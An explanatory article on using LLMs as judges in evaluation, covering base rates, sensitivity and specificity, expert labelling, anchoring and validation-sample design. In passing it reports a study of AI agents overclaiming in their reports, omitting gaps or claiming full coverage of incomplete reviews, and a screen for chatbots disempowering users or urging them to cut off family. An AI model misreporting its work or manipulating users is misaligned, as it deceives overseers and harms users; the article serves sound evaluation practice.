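# What LLM judges can and cannot certify: large-scale screening, expert review and human validation samples

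## What a judge's score measures, and the claims people rest on it

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels text against a stated criterion in place of a person. The text is usually the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or an agent's report on a finished job. Judges are cheap and fast, so evaluators now use them on collections too large for any team of people to read. Judges also make mistakes, so their results contain errors. How much those errors matter depends on the claim the results are used to support.

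### From item to verdict

Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations between its chatbot and the public, and wants to find a harmful pattern, such as the chatbot urging users to cut off their friends or family. Each conversation is an *item*. The company writes a *criterion*, which states what counts as the pattern. If the grading has levels or separate parts, it writes a *rubric*, a longer set of instructions on what earns each grade and how to treat borderline cases. For each item, a program puts the criterion and the conversation into a prompt, sends it to the model and reads the *verdict* from the reply. The verdict may be yes or no, a grade out of ten, or one of several labels. Many prompts also ask for reasons.

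An LLM judge can assess a conversation using only the context in its prompt. If the conversation depends on something that happened a week earlier and the prompt leaves it out, the verdict can't reflect it. This could be serious in medicine, where the safety of advice depends on a patient's other illnesses and drugs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges and found none that assessed how the judge handled such context.

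In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each item its own verdict, and 42 of those 49 studies mainly used this method. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Pairwise comparison can reveal small differences that a grade out of ten would blur. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and a pairwise verdict doesn't show how many answers are bad, because the judge picks a winner even when both are.

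Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same prompt. Some evaluators therefore run the judge several times per item and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, changed their pairwise verdict on about 14% of identical repeats. The rate varied widely by task. On many of the 29 tasks the verdict never changed, but on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict 56% of the time.

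A stronger judge did much better in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete, deciding whether the agent's report admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. The researchers collected eight verdicts on each run. All eight agreed in 705 runs (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In 43 of the other 69 runs, the verdicts were split between omitting the gap and claiming full coverage, a distinction that a human reader might well find hard to draw too.

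Those are good figures for stability, but they measure nothing else. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first and so would agree with itself perfectly across repeated runs. Running a judge eight times averages out the randomness in its verdicts but doesn't remove a mistake it makes every time.

### Where the method came from

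The name "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Others were trying the idea at about that time, but nobody had studied it systematically. Chatbots had become good at open-ended questions, which have many good answers. Older automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are close to useless for such questions. Human votes worked, but they were slow and somewhat expensive to collect.

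MT-Bench was a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 also judged the answers and agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Such a judge is appealing because it seems about as good as another person, costs a tiny fraction as much, and writes out its reasons.

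The 85% counts only the comparisons in which both sides named a winner. Including ties, along with verdicts that reversed when the two answers swapped places (which count as ties), lowers agreement to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% by chance. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but that level of agreement is much less impressive.

The same paper by Zheng and colleagues, which launched the use of LLMs as judges, also reported considerable problems with the method. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer. These models are long obsolete, and so are the exact rates.

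The use of LLM judges nevertheless grew quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, and LLM judges had overtaken human evaluation, which 43% used.

Accounts of MT-Bench often omit that it measured which answers people *prefer*. Human votes determine the answer to that question, so agreement with people is the right measure. But people can be wrong about whether a chatbot urged somebody to leave their family, or whether a diagnosis is right.

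### Ground truth, reference label, judge's score

*Ground truth* is the correct answer to the evaluator's question about an item, whether or not anyone has established it. A *reference label* is the label that qualified people assign by a stated procedure. It is the best available stand-in for ground truth, but it can be wrong, because experts disagree with one another and can also agree on something false. The *judge's score* is what the model returned.

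Evaluators cannot compare a judge with ground truth directly, so they compare it with reference labels on a *validation sample*, a set of items that both the judge and people have labelled (some papers call it a calibration set). Any resulting error rate depends on an assumption about the people. In a footnote in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that the humans either agree or have a fixed protocol for settling disagreements.

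Replacing people with a second model is difficult because models share blind spots. Li and colleagues point out that a judge from the same family as the system under test may pass an error because the same training left both models unable to recognise it. The two models then agree, and their agreement looks just like accuracy. In 27 of the 49 healthcare studies, the only judges came from the GPT family. This matters because GPT models are also common among the systems tested.

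### What people want to claim

With 100,000 verdicts on file, the company might want to say any of the following.

- Such cases exist. At least one conversation in the collection shows the chatbot urging a user to cut off their family.
- This item is a case. The conversation that one particular user had last Tuesday shows the pattern, and somebody should get in touch with that user.
- A certain share of the items are cases. The pattern turns up in 1% of conversations.
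- A has more than B. The new version of the chatbot does this more often than the old one did.
- The search missed almost none. Among the conversations that the judge passed over, hardly any show the pattern.

These claims need different evidence, and a judge that is adequate for one can be worthless for another. *Screening* means using the judge to select items, or to suggest patterns, for people to examine. *Certifying* a claim means supporting it with a stated error bound that does not depend on trusting the judge.

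### Four cells

The figures in this example are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not findings about a real chatbot. Of the company's 100,000 conversations, 1,000 (1%) actually show the harmful pattern. The judge catches 90% of these and correctly clears 97% of the rest. Each conversation therefore falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
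|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the pattern | 900 (true positives) | 100 (missed cases, or false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Does not show it | 2,970 (false positives) | 96,030 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,870 | 96,130 | 100,000 |

In practice, the company sees only the bottom row, which shows that the judge flagged 3,870 conversations and did not flag the other 96,130. Everything above that row depends on ground truth, which the company can learn only by having people read conversations.

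All the usual error measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | true share of items that have the property | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
| Raw judge rate | share of items the judge labels positive, before any correction | 3,870 / 100,000 = 3.87% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | share of true positives that the judge labels positive | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Specificity | share of true negatives that the judge labels negative | 96,030 / 99,000 = 97% |
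| Positive predictive value (or precision) | share of flagged items that are true positives | 900 / 3,870 = 23.3% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.90 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.87 |

The term "true positive" is used in two senses here. In the definitions of sensitivity and specificity, "true positives" are all the items that have the property (the row total of 1,000), and "true negatives" are all the items that lack it (the row total of 99,000). In the four cells and in the definition of positive predictive value, a true positive is an item that has the property and that the judge flagged.

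People are usually surprised that a fairly good judge can have such a low positive predictive value. More than three quarters of what this judge flags is wrong because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a 3% error rate on the harmless ones produces far more flags than a 90% success rate on the harmful ones. Positive predictive value depends on this mix because it is calculated down a column of the table, whereas sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one row. If 20% of conversations showed the pattern, a judge with the same two rates would flag 18,000 real cases and 2,400 false ones, and 88% of its flags would be right.

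Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when cases are rare. The judge in the example scores 96.9%, while a program that never flags anything scores 99%. That program has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, so its Youden's J is zero, meaning that its label carries no information about the item. Flagging 30% of conversations at random also gives a J of zero.

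The raw judge rate overstates the harm almost fourfold, 3.87% against a true 1%. A formula in Lee and colleagues shows where the excess comes from. Write θ for the base rate. On average,

raw judge rate = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

and with the example's numbers that is 0.87 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.0387. The second term does not contain θ at all. If the chatbot had never once harmed anybody, this judge would still flag 3% of its conversations. The bias also changes direction. False positives and missed cases balance when θ equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%. Below that base rate the raw figure is too high, and above it too low: if half of all conversations were harmful, the judge would flag 46.5%. Someone who knows the judge's two error rates can run the formula backwards and recover θ, which is how the correction of a raw rate works.

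If the judge repeats the same mistakes on every run, running it more times would not lower the 3.87%. Collecting more conversations, even a million, would make the estimate of the raw rate more precise, but the raw rate would still be wrong.

The cell with the 100 missed cases is the hardest to examine. These cases are among the 96,130 conversations the judge did not flag, about one in every 961, and the verdicts don't distinguish them from the rest. To learn about them, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, called a *missed-case sample*, and at that rate a small sample will probably contain none.

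Real screens face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a large search through conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for signs that the exchange was disempowering the user. To check the classifiers, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 labels. The researchers deliberately oversampled conversations that the model had predicted to be severe. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 50 would contain half a case on average. They checked the rarest patterns less, relying partly on the argument that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections across the larger dataset.

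The argument does hold for false positives, because they are a subset of the flags and a low raw rate therefore limits how many there can be. But a low raw rate doesn't limit missed cases or guarantee a high positive predictive value. When a pattern is rare enough, even a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

### How often anyone checks

All of these error measures require reference labels, which much published work lacks. The most detailed count of such work comes from a single subfield, uncertainty quantification. Researchers there build methods that attach a confidence level to a model's answer, so that users can discard the doubtful ones. To test such a method, they need a person or an automated system to decide which answers were correct.

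In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) examined 67 such papers published between 2020 and March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. In 61 of them (91%), an automated judge decided what was correct. Fourteen of those 61 (23%) checked the judge against people.

The 61 papers counted as "automated" include some that used programs to look for an exact match with a stored answer or count overlapping words, and seven whose way of judging Ilia and Aziz could not identify. Only 26 used an LLM judge. Going by the list of papers in Ilia and Aziz's appendix, eight of those 26 (31%) checked the judge against people. That is slightly better than the headline figure, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference.

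The wider survey by Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of 679 text-generation papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37.4%) compared it with human judgements. Another 179 had both judge and human ratings but reported no comparison, although about three quarters of these had measured at least one identical quality both ways and so already had the data to make one.

Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers, so their count is also a judge's output, and they tested it. On 110 papers that people also labelled, the models found every paper that used an LLM judge (a sensitivity of 100%), and 84% of the papers they marked as using one did. This test came before a filter that removed many off-topic papers. People and the model agreed on whether a paper had validated its judge in 88.9% of a sample of 90. The 37.4% could therefore be off by several points, but the true figure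 is unlikely to be a comfortable majority.

Human experts took some part in the evaluation in 36 of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed. The median number of experts in those 36 studies was three. The other 13 studies (26.5%) involved none.

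## Making expert labels fit to serve as the reference

Expert labels can make a poor reference, because the experts may have worked to different standards or gone along with the LLM judge. Published work often gives readers no way to tell whether this happened. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, cites an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

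In a sound procedure, someone first writes the criterion, then finds people qualified to apply it, then tries both out in a small pilot. At least two people then label every item independently. An adjudicator, another qualified person, settles the disagreements where possible, and the evaluator records the rest.

### The criterion, the people and the pilot

Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Adding reviewers won't fix this, because the criterion doesn't cover omissions. The organisation has to decide whether an omission counts before anyone starts labelling.

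The company with 100,000 conversations would have the same problem. "Urging a user to cut off friends or family" is unclear when the chatbot advises somebody to leave a violent partner, or agrees with a user who has already decided to stop speaking to his brother. The written criterion should settle such cases, preferably with an example of each. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes similarly detailed guides and says that outside mental health and safety experts review them. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

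Who should review the answers depends on the criterion. As Tallam points out, a department official knows whether the chatbot quoted a rule accurately, while a citizen knows whether people can follow the instructions. An evaluator who cares about both needs two criteria and two kinds of reviewer.

A pilot shows whether people can apply the criterion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran one before asking crowdworkers to label quotations from group conversations in New York about Covid vaccination. The workers had a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family. In the pilot, 15 people labelled the same 19 quotations, and their agreement was low to medium, depending on the theme. The researchers then used some of the labels that nearly everyone agreed on as test questions in the main task, to check that workers understood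 it.

When experts disagree this much in a pilot, the evaluator should usually rewrite the criterion and run the pilot again. The pilot items don't belong in the validation sample, because the new wording was fitted to them.

### Hiding the judge's verdict

Showing reviewers the judge's verdict and asking whether it is right would be quicker, but it risks *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, especially when it is plausible. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

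Majorities of people working without suggestions confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81–87% when people saw its suggestions first. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people confirmed rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Anyone looking only at agreement between reviewers would have concluded that the labelling had improved.

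These labels made the model look better than it was. GPT-4's average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions, although the model output was the same. The findings about New Yorkers changed too. Unaided reviewers found 4 quotations in which a speaker based the vaccine decision on data, while reviewers who had seen the suggestions found 19. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident in their answers.

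These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist better. Relying on experts to do so is a poor gamble, since hiding a verdict takes almost no effort.

Reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts or be able to infer them. If they know that the judge flagged every item in their pile, they know the verdicts, so the pile should also include unflagged items, in random order. Reviewers also should not see each other's labels until both have finished.

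### How often experts agree

Even well-qualified people disagree a good deal. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had three language models score 12 science curriculum units for American schools on a nine-item rubric, from 0 to 3. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score and with the reasons for it. The study reports the consistency between the two experts as *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

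kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts reached about 0.29 in physical science, 0.47 in life science and 0.49 in earth science. They could see the models' scores, so these figures measure how similarly they reacted to those scores. They might well have agreed less if they had scored blind.

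In one physical science lesson, children build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because the pupils predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing explicitly prompts them to use ideas such as force, so the lesson could pass for arts and crafts. The experts disagreed about what counts as teaching science; neither had overlooked anything in the lesson.

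OpenAI reports similar disagreement among clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations, and agreement on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. These figures are raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.29 to 0.49. An agreement of 74% would be a kappa of 0.48 if two clinicians each marked half the responses undesirable, but only 0.19 if each marked a fifth undesirable, because they would then agree 68% of the time by chance. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw agreement, the kappa and the share of items that each reviewer marked positive.

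High agreement shows that the labels are consistent (*reliability*), but not that they measure the right thing (*validity*). Tallam gives the example of five reviewers who agree with each other but are all wrong because they share a misunderstanding. If the rubric for the government chatbot rewarded accuracy and ignored omissions, all five would pass the answer with the missing deadline. To test validity, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the group, such as a few items whose answers were established by other means. In medicine, these could be cases in which later tests confirmed the diagnosis.

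### Items with more than one defensible label

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Tallam suggests that the evaluator should correct the label if a reviewer missed a date, but should change the rubric and recheck the earlier batches if the rubric omitted the deadline. Some disputes are about priorities, such as whether a customer service bot should offer a refund at once or try troubleshooting first. The institution has to decide those itself rather than leave them to a majority vote among hired labellers.

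*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes two other causes. A task is ambiguous when it gives too little context to settle the answer, and vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". More context may resolve the ambiguity, and a better definition may resolve the vagueness. Some items will still have several reasonable labels after all this work. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

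Most evaluators take a majority vote on such items. Suppose ten experts read one conversation. Two think that only "yes" is defensible, two think that only "no" is, and six would accept either. When told to pick one, five of those six choose "no" and one chooses "yes", so "no" wins by seven votes to three. A judge that also rates both answers as reasonable, but tends to output "yes" in such cases, then counts as wrong, even though eight of the ten experts would have accepted its answer.

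Keeping the whole distribution, 30% "yes" and 70% "no", preserves more information than the vote but doesn't solve this problem. An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives the reason in a formula for the labels observed on one item:

O = F(E θ*)

Here θ* is the share of experts who would hold each view after careful thought: only "yes", only "no", or both. E gives the probabilities that a lapse of attention turns one view into another, and F gives the probabilities of each forced choice, given the view. With no lapses, the share of "yes" labels in the example is 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3. Three experts who hold only "yes" and seven who hold only "no" would also produce 0.3, so we can't distinguish the two situations from the labels alone.

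Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "both are reasonable" option serves the same purpose. They tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than the judge chosen by their method.

Even when an item can have several accepted answers, an evaluator who wants to report a rate must decide how many experts have to accept "yes" before the item counts as a case. With a cutoff of half, the conversation above is a case, though by majority vote it was not. The cutoff is a policy choice, and the evaluator should set it before seeing the judge's results.

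### How expert errors distort the judge's measured errors

Ordinary labeling mistakes weaken the reference even when every item has one right answer. Suppose a validation sample contains 1,200 conversations, 200 of which show the harmful pattern. As before, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. One expert labels every conversation and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the pattern is present. That accuracy may be too high an assumption, because two people who were each right 85% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree on 74.5% of items, which is about how often OpenAI's clinicians agreed.

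| Truth | Expert's label | Conversations | Of these, judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the pattern | Yes | 180 | 162 |
| Shows the pattern | No | 20 | 18 |
| Does not show it | Yes | 100 | 3 |
| Does not show it | No | 900 | 27 |

The expert marked 280 conversations "yes", and the judge flagged 165 of them. The judge's measured sensitivity is therefore 59%, although its real sensitivity is 90%. Most of the apparent misses come from the 100 harmless conversations that the expert marked "yes" by mistake, most of which the judge cleared. Measured specificity is 95%, a little below the real 97%.

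*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula for a judge's raw rate to the human labels too. The expert has a Youden's J of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and so marks 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.1, or 23.3%, of the conversations positive, though the true rate is 16.7%. An evaluator who knows the expert's two error rates can recover the true rate as (0.233 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.167.

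To learn those two rates, the evaluator needs a smaller set of items labeled through a more careful process. Without that set, one label per item generally can't determine the true rate, and more labels from the same expert won't help.

Correcting the judge's error rates also requires assuming that the judge and the expert make mistakes independently on items with the same true label. This will often be false. For example, a sarcastic conversation could easily fool both. Suppose all 30 of the judge's false flags fell among the 100 harmless conversations that the expert also got wrong. Measured specificity would then be 98%, which is higher than the judge's true specificity.

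### When the judge is right and the expert is wrong

In the table, the judge and the expert disagree about 160 conversations, and the judge is right about 115 of them. An evaluator who treats the expert as infallible would count all 160 as errors by the judge. An evaluator who always sides with the judge would be wrong about the other 45.

Blind adjudication avoids both mistakes. The adjudicator first labels the conversation using only the criterion. The evaluator then shows the adjudicator the two earlier labels and the reasons for them, without saying which came from the judge, and lets the adjudicator revise. This second step helps because either earlier label may rest on a sentence the adjudicator missed. LLM judges tend to write in a recognisable style, so it is safer to show only the passages that each set of reasons relies on. The evaluator keeps both the adjudicator's first label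 and the final one to see how often the reasons changed the result.

The adjudicator should also check a random sample of the items on which the judge and the expert agreed. If a perfect adjudicator settled only the 160 disagreements, the measured sensitivity would be 91% and the specificity 97.3%, both very close to the truth. This works because the judge's and the expert's mistakes in the table are independent. In the version where they share 30 false flags, those flags count as agreements, so nobody rechecks them and the judge's measured specificity comes out at 100%. Both marked 192 conversations positive in that version, including the 30 harmless ones, so a random sample of 50 from those 192 would contain about eight harmless conversations.

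Some items will stay disputed even after this, and the record should mark them as such, with each reviewer's label and reasons. It should also state who the reviewers were, which version of the rubric they used and whether they saw any model output before labeling. The evaluator can then calculate the judge's error rates with and without the disputed items. For example, a judge that catches 180 of 200 settled cases and flags 5 of 20 disputed items has a sensitivity of 90% if none of the disputed items count as cases and 84% if all of them do.

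## Testing the judge against the experts

Once the expert labels are settled, the evaluator can measure how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. The measurements apply only to the model version, prompt and method of reading the verdict used in the test, so the evaluator should fix all three before drawing the validation sample.

### Drawing the validation sample

The simplest design is a random sample from the collection the judge will be used on. The sample should exclude any conversation that someone used to write the prompt or included in it as an example. An evaluator who wants to try five prompts and keep the best should compare them on a separate set of conversations, because the best prompt's lead over the others will be partly due to luck.

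Random sampling works well for estimating specificity. A random sample of a thousand of the company's conversations would include about 990 harmless ones, enough to place the judge's specificity between about 96% and 98%. Sensitivity depends only on the harmful conversations, and the sample would include only about ten of them.

| Harmful conversations in the sample | Judge catches | 95% interval for sensitivity | Random conversations needed at a 1% base rate |
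|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% | 20,000 |

(These are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that behaves well in small samples.)

Few companies will pay experts to read 20,000 conversations. A cheaper design has them read, say, 500 flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones. The flagged half would include about 116 real cases and 384 false alarms, and the unflagged half might include one missed case. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 57%, both badly wrong, because flagged conversations make up half the sample but under 4% of the collection. The evaluator has to weight each conversation by the number it represents, which is 7.74 for a flagged one and 192 for an unflagged one. Weighting corrects the specificity to 97%. It gives a sensitivity of 82%, but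 that estimate depends on one or two conversations, since it would have been 100% with no missed case in the sample and 70% with two.

Another option is to add harmful conversations from elsewhere, such as user complaints or examples written by experts. This is the easiest way to build a sample like the earlier one of 1,200 conversations with 200 cases. The resulting sensitivity estimate is precise, but it applies to the added cases, which may be more blatant than the ones in the collection.

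Whatever the design, the evaluator should publish the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and report sensitivity and specificity separately, each with a confidence interval. A judge that will work in several languages or on several topics needs separate figures for each. For graded scores, comparing the judge's average score with the experts' at each level of quality also helps, because a judge can be right on average overall but wrong at both ends of the scale.

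### Why percentage agreement misleads

Many papers report only the share of items on which the judge and the experts agree. If the experts make no mistakes, this share equals the judge's accuracy, so on this measure too the company's judge scores lower (96.9%) than a program that never flags anything (99%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge flags 3.87% of conversations and the experts mark 1%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would agree on 0.0387 × 0.01 + 0.9613 × 0.99, or 95.21%. The judge's kappa is therefore

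(0.9693 − 0.9521) / (1 − 0.9521) ≈ 0.36

and the program that never flags anything gets zero. But Youden's J for the same judge is 0.87, which sounds like a different judge altogether. The two measures are linked by a formula, in which θ is the base rate and r the raw judge rate:

kappa = 2 × J × θ(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)r]

J depends only on sensitivity and specificity, so it stays the same as cases become rarer, while kappa falls because false alarms come to outnumber real cases.

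| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | Youden's J | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the company's collection) | 96.9% | 0.36 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 16.7% (the sample of 1,200) | 95.8% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 86% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 97% |

Agreement is highest in the row where the flags are most often wrong. The table also shows how an evaluator could unintentionally mislead people by reporting a kappa of 0.85 from a sample with a high proportion of cases, then using the judge on a collection where its kappa is 0.36.

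J also has a weakness, because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. A judge with 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity also has a J of 0.87, but it would flag 10,870 of the company's conversations for people to read, instead of 3,870.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee an accurate rate estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge's agreement rate is r, its bias (the raw judge rate minus the true rate) can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. The disagreements, which make up 1 − r of all items, are either false alarms, which raise the raw rate, or missed cases, which lower it. The bias is the difference between these two shares, so it reaches 1 − r in one direction or the other when all the disagreements are of the same kind.

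The company's judge disagrees with the experts on 3.07% of conversations. False alarms make up 2.97 points of that and missed cases 0.10, so its bias is +2.87 points, close to the upper limit of +3.07. Its bias can't get near the lower limit of −3.07, because only 1% of conversations are harmful and the judge can't miss more than that. When cases are common, a large bias is possible in either direction. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench would allow a bias of 15 points either way, more than enough to change which of two similar systems scores higher.

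A judge can even be unbiased and agree with the experts almost all the time, yet be useless for estimating a rate. Suppose a program flags 1% of the company's conversations at random. Its raw rate is exactly right on average, and it agrees with the experts 98% of the time, but its J is zero. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge is possible at any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%. Using its scores to estimate a rate would save no expert labels. Even a useful judge can save at most half of the expert labels when it is no more accurate than the system it scores.

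### Forty-eight out of fifty

Many validation samples are small. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026), five automated methods looked for security flaws in 50 pieces of code, each with one known vulnerability, and produced 912 findings in total. GPT-5.4 judged whether each finding matched the known flaw, using the flaw's public description and the patch that fixed it.

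The check on this judge was well designed. Two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions, and they agreed with each other on all 50. The judge agreed with them on 48, or 96%. The 95% interval is roughly 87% to 99%, so the judge's error rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 8.

Both errors were real matches that the judge rejected, and this matters more than the 96% agreement rate. The methods found the known flaw 122 times, so about one finding in seven or eight was a match. A random sample of 50 would therefore contain about seven matches. If it contained exactly seven, the judge caught five, a sensitivity of 71% with an interval from 36% to 92%. A judge that rejected everything would then have agreed with the students on 43 of the 50.

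Besides checking the sample, Liu and Böhme checked every finding that the judge accepted as a match, across all five methods, and found one wrong acceptance. The accepted matches are therefore about as reliable as the human checks. Liu and Böhme did not check all of the nearly 800 rejections, so the number of flaws counted for each method is a minimum. By this count, their own method, CREED, found 39 of the 50 flaws. When they reviewed the 11 failures by hand, they found that two were the judge's mistakes.

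### Can the judge replace an annotator?

All these measures compare the judge with a reference label. People who want to replace human annotators with LLMs reasonably object that individual experts don't match the reference perfectly either, so a judge that replaces one expert only has to be about as good as that expert.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this argument into a statistical test. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

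1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, work out how well the judge's label fits the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the absent annotator's label fits them. With yes-or-no labels, the fit is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge fits at least as well as the absent annotator, called ρᶠ, and the share on which the annotator fits at least as well as the judge, called ρʰ. Ties count towards both.
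3. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that people cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 when the annotators were experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test is a paired t-test on the item-by-item differences.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the fact that several tests give several chances of a lucky result.
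5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the judge passed. If it is at least half, the judge passes overall.

Suppose three experts label 100 conversations and agree on all of them. The judge's labels match theirs, except that it flags ten harmless conversations. Against each expert, ρᶠ is 0.90 and ρʰ is 1.00. The difference of 0.10 is well below the allowance of 0.2, and the t statistic is (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.030, or about −3.3, so the judge beats all three experts and passes. With an allowance of 0.1, it would fail against all three.

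This judge never did better than an expert, and its raw rate is ten points too high. It still passes because the test allows the judge to be somewhat worse than a person and doesn't measure whether its errors are all in the same direction. This problem is worse when harm is rare. If one of the 100 conversations is harmful and the judge flags nothing, ρᶠ is 0.99, ρʰ is 1.00, and the judge passes easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, and anyone looking for rare harms should use it, or at least test on a sample with many harmful conversations.

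They ran the standard version of the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tasks ranged from rating emotional support for queer teenagers to describing skin lesions in photographs. Given only instructions, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. Nearly all the models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench, even with better prompts. MT-Bench had only three experts and about two labels per item, so the test had little power to detect a good judge there.

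A model that passes on a whole dataset can also fail on parts of it. The colour and shape of a skin lesion both matter when screening for melanoma. Every model that could read images passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with shape, such as whether the border was irregular.

Passing the test supports using this judge, with this prompt, in place of one more annotator of the same kind, on similar items and for the same criterion. It doesn't show that the judge's raw rate is accurate or that an individual verdict is right, so Calderon and colleagues go too far when they write that researchers can confidently rely on the model's labels once they have applied the procedure. The result also depends heavily on who the annotators were, because weak annotators are easy to beat. Calderon and colleagues recognise this, and advise researchers to publish the annotators' agreement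 and to set ε below 0.1 when agreement is low. They also prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge for categorical labels always reproduces the majority vote, including any mistakes.

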